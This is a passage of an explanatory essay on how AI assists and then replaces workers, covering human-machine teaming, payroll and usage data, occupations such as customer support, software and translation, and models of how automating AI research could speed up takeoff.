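When a person and a machine are equally accurate, she helps if she is even slightly more likely to overrule it when she is right than when she is wrong. If the machine is 95 percent accurate and she is 85 percent accurate, she has to be 3.4 times as likely. If the machine improves to 99 percent, she has to be 17 times as likely, even though she is as good at the work as before. In the hotel review experiment, people had to be about 2.2 times as likely, if their mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, and they evidently fell short.

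People and machines often make mistakes on the same cases, because those cases are hard for both. If the person in the example correctly answered only 50 of the 100 questions the machine got wrong, while still scoring 85 percent overall, the required ratio would rise from 3.4 to 5. The example also assumes she stays equally attentive through all 2,000 questions, which is hard to do over long periods.

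Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the same problem in chess. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. With partners of similar strength, the better one alone scored 40 percent against a common opponent. A strong chess program acting as manager raised the team's score to about 50 percent. A manager trained only to recognise which partner did better in which positions raised it to 54 percent, which suggests that information about the partners' strengths can help a manager more than skill at chess.

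As Leela became much stronger than Maia, neither manager could make the team better than Leela alone. A manager that could play out both moves against the actual opponent still produced large gains. It rarely chose Maia's move, so Maia's useful contributions were few but important. No human partner can test moves this way during a game, so these gains show the potential value of Maia's moves rather than what a real team could achieve.

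### Why board games may mislead

A commenter named norswap replied to Gwern, doubting that anyone could generalise to all human work from games with complete information and a limited set of moves. Gwern answered that the economist Tyler Cowen and the chess champion Garry Kasparov had made the same generalisation when teams of humans and computers were winning at chess. That is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't make chess a sound basis for conclusions about other work, whether those teams are winning or losing.

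Programs became superhuman at chess and Go partly because they could play millions of games and learn from every result, but a program can't run a company a million times to see which strategy works. Both games also have a fixed goal, whereas an architect's client may discover what she wants only after seeing a few designs. She can still improve the result by saying what she wants, even when the AI draws better than any architect. The better results on creative tasks are consistent with this, although most of those experiments used AI far weaker than today's.

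Open-ended work can also make it harder for people to help. Freestyle chess players learned within hours whether a move had worked, and over many games they could learn when to distrust a particular program. A manager who overrules an AI's advice on whom to hire may never find out how the rejected candidate would have done. She may be right to overrule the AI more often than a chess player would be, but she has less chance to learn when her own judgment is better.

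## Where AI stands now between assistant and agent

So far, firms' records show people handing more work to AI agents outside games and experiments. Firms are also hiring fewer young workers for the jobs most exposed to AI, but there have been few layoffs.

### Five kinds of conversation

Anthropic's Economic Index reports track whether people use Claude as an assistant or hand work over to it. A Claude model sorts a sample of conversations into five types, two of which Anthropic counts as automation. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and takes the result. In a *feedback loop*, the user hands over a task but then sends the result back for changes, such as making an email more casual. In the other three types, which Anthropic counts as augmentation, the user develops a piece of work with Claude (*task iteration*), asks Claude to check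 their own work (*validation*) or asks for an explanation (*learning*).

The first *Anthropic Economic Index report*, from February 2025, classed 43 percent of chat conversations as automation. The figure rose to 49 percent in the September edition, mainly because directive conversations had grown from 27 to 39 percent of the total. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that augmentation was ahead of automation again in November 2025.

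| Report | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 43% | 57% | – |
| September 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% automation |
| January 2026 | 45% | 52% | Mostly automation |
| March 2026 | – | Slightly higher | Automation sharply lower |
| June 2026 | No new split | No new split | No new split |

The chat figures rise and fall, so they don't show a steady move from assisting to replacing. In the March edition, automation fell sharply on the programming interface. But coding work was also moving from chat to the interface, where automation is more common, so automation could still have increased overall.

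Suppose chat and the interface each handle 200 requests, and 50 percent of those in chat and 80 percent of those on the interface are automated. That makes 260 automated requests out of 400, or 65 percent. Now suppose half of the chat requests move to the interface, while the automated share falls to 45 percent in chat and 75 percent on the interface. The total rises to 270 out of 400, or 67.5 percent, even though automation has become less common in both places.

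The June edition has better evidence of a shift towards agents. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code, its coding agent, with chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude made more of the decisions in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. About two thirds of the overall difference arose because people delegated more on the same tasks, and the gap remained when the products ran the same model. People who choose Claude Code may prefer to delegate more, but the comparison suggests that changing the product can turn an assistant into an agent without improving the model.

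The split also depends heavily on which interactions count as augmentation. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) reports that 78.7 percent of interactions in the Economic Index data are augmentation. It averages over tasks instead of conversations, and it counts feedback loops, 32.5 percent of its total, as augmentation. Under Anthropic's grouping, which treats feedback loops as automation, the paper's augmentation share would be about 46 percent.

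### Why a directive request is not a lost job

On the programming interface, a company's software usually sends the request, and nobody is there to discuss the answer. The request has to contain everything Claude needs, so it tends to look directive. A person may still work on the answer afterwards. For example, if an employee edits every reply Claude drafts for a support tool before sending it, Claude is assisting the employee, even though the exchange looks like automation in the log.

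Many directive requests also replace no paid work. The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that 42 percent of chat conversations in February were for personal use. Even a request that does replace paid work may be only one of many tasks in a job.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. The users who automated the most were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and their chances of finding a new job. This is weak evidence that automation is harmless, because the person who delegates a task may not be the one who used to do it. Ten percent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent.

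### Customer support

The best-known study of AI assistance at work is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It followed 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, as a software company gradually gave them a tool that suggested replies during text chats. With the tool, they resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved by about 30 percent, while the best workers gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly.

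The tool was trained on the conversations of the company's most successful agents, and beginners picked up some of their methods from it. During outages, people who had used the tool still did better than they had before they got it, so they had evidently learned something. This was an assisting phase, although the best agents gained little from the tool and had supplied the data that made them easier to replace.

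Employment figures now suggest that some replacement has begun. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, a fall of about 2 percent a year. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left call centres moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

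Employment in the Philippines seems to contradict this. Its industry association says contact centres and other business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both figures can be right, because the Philippine one includes back-office work as well as calls, and companies in rich countries may be cutting jobs at home while sending more of the remaining work to cheaper places. If they are, Philippine growth would be weak evidence of whether AI needs people in the long run.

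In the United States, the losses have fallen mainly on young workers. A review by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows that employment fell among the youngest customer service workers after 2022, while it held steady or grew among older ones. This is a little surprising because beginners gained the most from the tool. But a tool that makes a beginner nearly as good as a veteran already supplies much of what the beginner lacks, so the beginner's work becomes easier to automate.

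Some firms have tried to replace people too soon. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia set out to cut 45 call centre jobs. Switzer reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank reversed the decision the next month and admitted that it still needed the roles.

Customer support fits *help, then replacement* better than the other sequences, though a 5 percent fall in employment could be temporary. The software company began introducing its tool in late 2020, so if AI did cause the decline, it helped workers for about three years before employment peaked. Customer support differs from the cases of the weavers, horses and bank tellers, in which one technology helped and another replaced, because a language model that drafts a good reply for an employee can also send it to the customer. Improvements in the assistant are therefore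 a warning of replacement in customer support.

### Thirty thousand answers a month

In *Horses*, Andy Jones describes a much faster change. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

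The total number of answers therefore rose at least seven and a half times. If Jones's colleagues lost the same proportion of their questions as he did, people were still answering about 800 a month, or 2.6 percent of the total. If that share held, new staff would have had to ask 154,000 questions a month for people to answer 4,000 again.

In the invented claims office, a threefold increase in demand was enough to create jobs because every claim still needed some human work. Here demand grew much more, but most answers needed no one except the person asking. People probably wouldn't have bothered a colleague with many of the 30,000 questions, and the company was also hiring, so Claude didn't take over 30,000 answers that people would have written.

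For this one task, the sequence looks like *immediate replacement*, because Claude didn't first help Jones write his answers. But the new colleagues got an assistant that was always available, and the Economic Index would count a question such as "how does this part of the code work?" as learning, a form of augmentation. Someone reading only the usage data would see Claude helping a new engineer and miss the work it had taken over from Jones.

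Answering questions was only part of Jones's job, and he kept it. This is also one employee's account of one unusual company, but it is a useful example of how quickly a machine can take over a task once it can do all of it and nobody has to reorganise anything.

### Software

AI began helping programmers widely in 2021, when GitHub's Copilot started suggesting the next lines of code. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023), programmers using Copilot finished a small web server in 56 percent less time than those without it. The gains were less certain on harder work. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well took 19 percent longer when they could use the AI tools of the time.

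Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it (Anthropic 2025). According to Infobae's account of the company's securities filing, by September 2026 Claude was writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

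These two numbers suggest that Claude's share was well above 90 percent. If engineers still typed as much code as they did in 2024, their code would make up 1/45 of the new total, or about 2 percent. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of what engineers add. Engineers could write none of the code and still be essential if someone has to decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong.

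*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the report's figures on junior technical staff, whose share fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff.

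The company tripled in size over the same period. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, the number of junior technical staff doubled (3 × 14 / 21 = 2) even though their share fell. A company growing more slowly could easily have ended up with fewer of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) says researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing because it came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. Those doubts, and the fact that Anthropic builds the tools it was studying, are good reasons not to treat its experience as a forecast for other employers.

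According to Bessen's figures, the number of developers in the United States has grown by over 400,000 since 2022, even though AI has taken over most of the typing at the leading firms. This could be the first half of a pattern in which AI replaces tasks while jobs grow, but the job growth later reverses. It could also mean that AI will keep helping developers, and we can't tell which from developer numbers alone. A better sign would be whether an agent does worse alone than with an engineer, and the answer is changing quickly.

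### Translation

Translators have worked with machine drafts for much longer than programmers have. In *post-editing*, software translates a text and a person corrects it. *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) compared post-editing with translating from scratch, using 12 translators and texts from the software company Autodesk. The translators completed 74 percent more words an hour when post-editing.

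Whether that helps the translator depends on the price per word, and agencies usually pay less for post-editing. A translator who produces 74 percent more words an hour earns the same per hour if the rate per word falls to 57 percent of the old one (1 / 1.74). If it falls to half, she earns 13 percent less an hour. Clients would also have to order 74 percent more words to keep the same number of translators busy.

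Evidence suggests that translators' pay and jobs have both suffered. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. The respondents chose to take part, so the true shares may be lower. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares American regions with different rates of Google Translate adoption and estimates that machine translation prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

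That is a large number for a small occupation, but it refers to jobs that never appeared, not to a fall in the total. In its 2025 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expected the number of interpreters and translators to grow by 2 percent over ten years. That figure is hard to use because it combines the two groups, and interpreting in a hospital or a courtroom is quite different work from translating manuals.

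In Anthropic's June data, translation is one of the outputs that leave Claude the least autonomy, because the original text largely determines the answer. Work with so few decisions is easier to hand over completely, so Claude's low autonomy here should not reassure translators.

Written translation seems to be between help and replacement, and most resembles hand-loom weaving around 1820, when pay had fallen steeply but employment had not. The order of help and replacement varies within the occupation. A tourist who translates a menu with a phone would not have hired a translator, a company translating its manuals may keep one editor to do the work of several translators, and a publisher may still want a person to translate a novel.

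### Young workers and the payroll data

Changes in a few occupations may not show up in the job market as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for wider effects in records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in each month's data. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or do, and divided them into five groups.

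Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's main figure compares the two:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. There is no similar gap for experienced workers, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4 percent.

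Firms created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and young workers in exposed occupations were less likely to leave their jobs than before. The study also gives some support to Anthropic's classification of conversations. When an occupation's share of automated Claude use was one standard deviation higher, its employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less. Augmentation had no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth.

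Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap, and one of their own checks supports that caution. In firms they could follow since 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points after they adjusted for how many people in each occupation have a college degree. It was 8 points, which could be due to chance, after they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also do the kind of work people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the real effect.

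The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, but by late 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier positions.

Several other studies find little or no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It found that chatbots had not noticeably changed the workers' earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than about 2 percent. A 2025 study by the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found no clear disruption in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market, where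 unemployment was 4.2 percent (Fortune, 2026). Schickling agrees, and adds that the slowdown in hiring has been broad and not concentrated in fields that use AI heavily.

Most of these findings are compatible with *Canaries*. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of its sample. If they made up a tenth of an occupation and their employment was 19 percent too low, the whole occupation would be less than 2 percent smaller, which most surveys couldn't detect. The Danish data also predate wide use of agents. Schickling's claim about hiring is harder to reconcile, because *Canaries* finds that hiring of young people slowed most in the exposed occupations.

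Firms' accounts fit the payroll data. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports less hiring but few layoffs, based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, and only two companies had eliminated jobs and dismissed people, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more than most firms.

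A firm can shrink this way without dismissing anyone. If a fifth of its staff leave each year and it replaces half of them, it will be 27 percent smaller after three years. Nine of the companies had also cut outsourcing, including software development, customer support and legal work. Any resulting job losses would have been at their suppliers, some perhaps in other countries and so missing from American payroll data.

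## Automating AI research and the speed of takeoff

Most of the firms in those interviews use AI to do their ordinary work with fewer people. AI companies also use it to build better AI, and no earlier machine did the equivalent. Early power looms couldn't help anyone find a better way to dress the warp. Computers have long helped engineers design faster chips, but the engineers still did the research.

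An AI system that did AI research would improve the technology that assists people. It could therefore shorten the period in which AI assists AI researchers before replacing them, and then the same period in any other work the improved models could do. That makes AI research the most important occupation for the speed of takeoff, even though few people work in it.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old pace. The speed-up is then:

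speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole program. In the table, AI works 20 times as fast as people.

| Share of work AI does | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.95 | 16.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 20 |

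Most of the speedup comes late. If AI took over another tenth of the work every year, research would be 1.9 times as fast after five years, 6.9 times after nine and 20 times after ten. After the first five years, an observer might reasonably see AI as a helpful tool with modest effects. Modest effects while AI is assisting researchers are therefore only weak evidence that takeoff will be mild.

The formula also implies that even a few human tasks can limit how much research speeds up. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. As in the O-ring argument, the remaining human tasks matter more as machines improve, until machines can do those too.

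### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used Anthropic's figures to show that they don't. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half their time. If they had kept code and other work in fixed proportion, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the amount of code.

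Kwa's simplest alternative lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. If code output rises by a factor *M* and coding used to take a share *β* of a researcher's time, then:

researcher speed-up = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The fixed-mix formula gives only 1.8 if AI makes coding eight times as fast. Kwa's answer stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code substitutes for other research work.

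AI also leads people to do new tasks, many of them worth little. Kwa gives examples from METR of code nobody would have written by hand, including a web page for watching long agent runs and a rework of a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. A rough correction for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. His central guess is 2.5, counting only the help with coding. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog objects more broadly that the share of work done by AI means little if having AI changes what work a company does.

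The code counts have since become harder to interpret. By Kwa's simplest formula, the 45-fold rise reported in Anthropic's securities filing would mean a 6.7-fold speed-up. But the jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is probably partly due to differences in counting, or to agents producing a lot of code that hardly matters.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI labour doesn't supply it. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

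overall speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If the number of chips stays the same, AI that does all the work 20 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of only 5.2. At 90 percent automation the factor is 2.9, and at 50 percent it is 1.4. Most of the gain still comes late in automation, but the total gain is much smaller. More chips would increase it. Kwa says AI computing power is tripling every year, which by this rule makes research 1.6 times as fast even without help from AI.

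### What it means that Claude led 26 percent of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs. Anthropic used its own models to rate its research and development work, and estimated that Claude led 26 percent of it in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude mainly carried out the work while people supervised.

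That share can't be used as *f*, because Claude and people each do some of the work on projects the other leads. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 equal projects, and people do a tenth of the work on those. If people do all the work on the other 74, *f* is 23 percent. If Claude does four fifths of the work on them, *f* is 83 percent. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, the overall speed-up is 1.3 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

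The 26 percent is also a share of the company's current work, which includes work it would never have attempted without AI. The formula requires a share of the work it did before AI, weighted by how long people would have taken to do it.

The rise from under 1 percent is more informative than the level, if Anthropic's models rated the work the same way throughout. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 100 percent in early 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points passes 90 percent in February 2027.

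### How much faster research already is

METR has tried to measure the result directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding, that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

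METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

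Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than the automation of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

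Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a doubling caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

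#### Doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's result how much faster the researchers must be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training, and automating AI research speeds up only the methods. If each previously contributed half of the progress, doubling the overall rate while computing power grows at the same pace requires methods to improve three times as fast (1 + 3 = 4, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 before). Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

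Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

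In July, Kwa had guessed that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work only about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because she counts the computing power for training separately and allows for discoveries getting harder. If AI is 20 times as fast as people, the fixed-mix formula requires it to do 75 percent of the old work to reach Kwa's figure and 95 percent to reach Cotra's. Both shares are far above the 26 percent that Claude leads. If METR is right about the doubling, AI is probably doing much of the work on projects that people still lead.

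### Why some models give a fast takeoff and others a slow one

Davidson's 2023 framework estimates how long takeoff lasts from the size of a gap and the speed at which AI crosses it. The gap is the increase in effective computing power, from chips and better methods combined, that AI needs to go from performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. If AI needs ten thousand times as much and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI's help raises that growth to a hundredfold a year, takeoff lasts two. A smaller gap makes takeoff faster, but Davidson had to guess its size because there was almost no data at the time on AI doing research.

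The AI Futures Model separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing what to try next. In the model, AI automates coding first, and the length of takeoff then depends largely on how fast AI's research taste improves. Kwa says the project combines labour and computing power roughly as he combines code and other work, so neither labour nor computing power strictly limits the other.

A little evidence suggests that AI's research taste is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude tried to pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. This is progress on the part of the job that people were expected to keep longest, though choosing the next step in a session is easier than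 choosing what to study for a year.

#### Whether each improvement makes the next one quicker

Forethought has studied what happens after AI does all the research, partly in work by Davidson. Suppose that doubling the quality of AI's methods doubles the effective number of AI researchers, and that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes nine (12 × 1.5 / 2), the one after takes just under seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and progress slows.

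Limited computing power can turn the acceleration in the favourable case into a slight slowdown. If labour and computing power matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, twice as many researchers do only 1.4 times as much research. The second doubling then takes almost 13 months instead of nine. Forecasters who agree about what AI can do may therefore still disagree about takeoff because they make different assumptions about computing power.

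In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a 60 percent chance that this feedback would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. Cotra argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

#### Weak links in the whole economy

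The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach much slower results by modelling the whole economy. They start by supposing that machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *c* of output, while everything else stays the same. Output then grows by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

As in the model of data-driven automation, σ measures how readily the economy shifts towards tasks that have become cheap. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the remaining tasks weak links that strongly limit output. If *c* is a third, roughly the share they give to cognitive work, output rises by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75 instead, output would more than triple.

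"Everything else" includes the people who used to do the cognitive work, so the calculation leaves them idle. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 78 percent even with σ at 0.3. That is too optimistic for the first few years, since an accountant can't immediately do an electrician's job. But the calculated gain is small partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs.

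Jones and Tonetti's full model does let people move, and lets automation produce ideas that lead to more automation. They run it with two rates of improvement, one from American private business and the other from the computer industry. The figures come from their March 2026 draft.

| | AI continues past automation | AI makes every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
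| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Result by 2060 | Income per person 13% above its old trend | Infinite income, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent, rather than the current 13. They warn that the numbers may change again, and one of their checks supports this. They used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks had been automated. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on how much machines outpaced people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

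The model also predicts a slow takeoff because research in it automates only as quickly as the rest of the economy, with ideas produced by the same mix of machines and people as everything else. It leaves out the main reason other forecasters expect a fast takeoff, which is that an AI company could automate its own research years before anyone automates kindergartens. METR's finding about one company is therefore weak evidence against Jones and Tonetti's growth figures, and those figures are weak evidence against a fast takeoff in AI capabilities.

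| Model | What it measures | What makes it fast | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Share of cognitive tasks AI could do | A small gap between partial and full automation | A large gap |
| AI Futures Model | Progress from automated coding to superintelligence | Rapidly improving research taste | Taste that lags behind coding |
| Forethought | Progress after AI does all AI research | Each improvement speeds up the next | Discoveries get harder, or chips run short |
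| Jones and Tonetti | Output of the whole economy | Machines improve as fast as computers have | Tasks that only people can do |

### Signs to expect before full automation

Because these models make such different assumptions, we need ways to test them before takeoff is over. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt worked out what people should see along the way if Anthropic's forecast were right. The company expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Greenblatt gave this about a 6 percent chance, so the dates below are not his own forecast. He took them from the AI 2027 scenario and compressed its timeline to fit Anthropic's deadline.

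| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do alone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | – |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Engineering tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Engineering tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research and development |
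| March 2027 | – | "Powerful AI" |

If AI is 20 times as fast as people, these speed-ups correspond to it doing about 24, 47, 70 and 84 percent of the engineers' old work, and then all of it in December. That is a surprisingly steady rise, averaging between five and six percentage points a month. In nine months, engineers would go from nearly twice as productive to unnecessary, without any sudden jump in what AI could do.

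Greenblatt also listed signs that are easier to recognise. By September, AI should complete 90 percent of tasks that take a few weeks, and usually notice when it has failed. By October or November, it should be able to rebuild a huge, easily checked program from scratch, such as the compiler for the programming language Rust. He gave little weight to the share of code AI writes, because Anthropic's employees had reported speed-ups of only 20 to 40 percent when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

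AI has advanced faster than Greenblatt expected. He based his scepticism largely on METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete half of the time, which pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, reached "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate.

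The estimated speed-ups also look close to those in the sketch, or ahead of them. Kwa's central guess for the second quarter was 2.5, compared with almost 3 in the sketch for June. Cotra's for the autumn was about 10, compared with 5 in the sketch for September. But both inferred their figures from code counts and test scores, and Cotra's figure covers researchers' work as a whole, not just engineering.

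Task length would be a better test, because a company could give agents a random sample of its own engineering tasks and count how many they finished. But only the company can run that test, and METR's assessment shows how much of the evidence may stay private. The 26 percent that Claude led in August is also inconclusive, because in the sketch people still do much of the research until early 2027.

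### What past automation can add to the models

In every model here, machines take over research or other work bit by bit, so all of the models are compatible with an early period in which machines help workers. The clearest example is the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth is almost identical for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always keep 3 percent of tasks. Growth then explodes in the first case and eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year in the second. Knowing that machines usually help before they replace would not tell anyone during those 75 years which case they were in.

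History is more useful for estimating particular numbers in a model. Jones and Tonetti used it to estimate how fast machines improve compared with people, but the rate varies by industry, and history can't show which industry AI resembles. Their model predicts a barely noticeable acceleration by 2060 if it uses the rate for private business as a whole, and an explosion before then if it uses the rate for computers.

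The cases of bank tellers and Amazon's bookshop suggest that models with a fixed list of tasks may predict too slow a takeoff, because a redesign can remove a weak link. An AI company held up by human code review could stop reviewing most code long before AI could review it as well as its engineers. AT&T's 89 years suggest that these models may predict too fast a change in the rest of the economy, because a fast takeoff in AI research may take much longer to reach firms that have to change many connected tasks at once.

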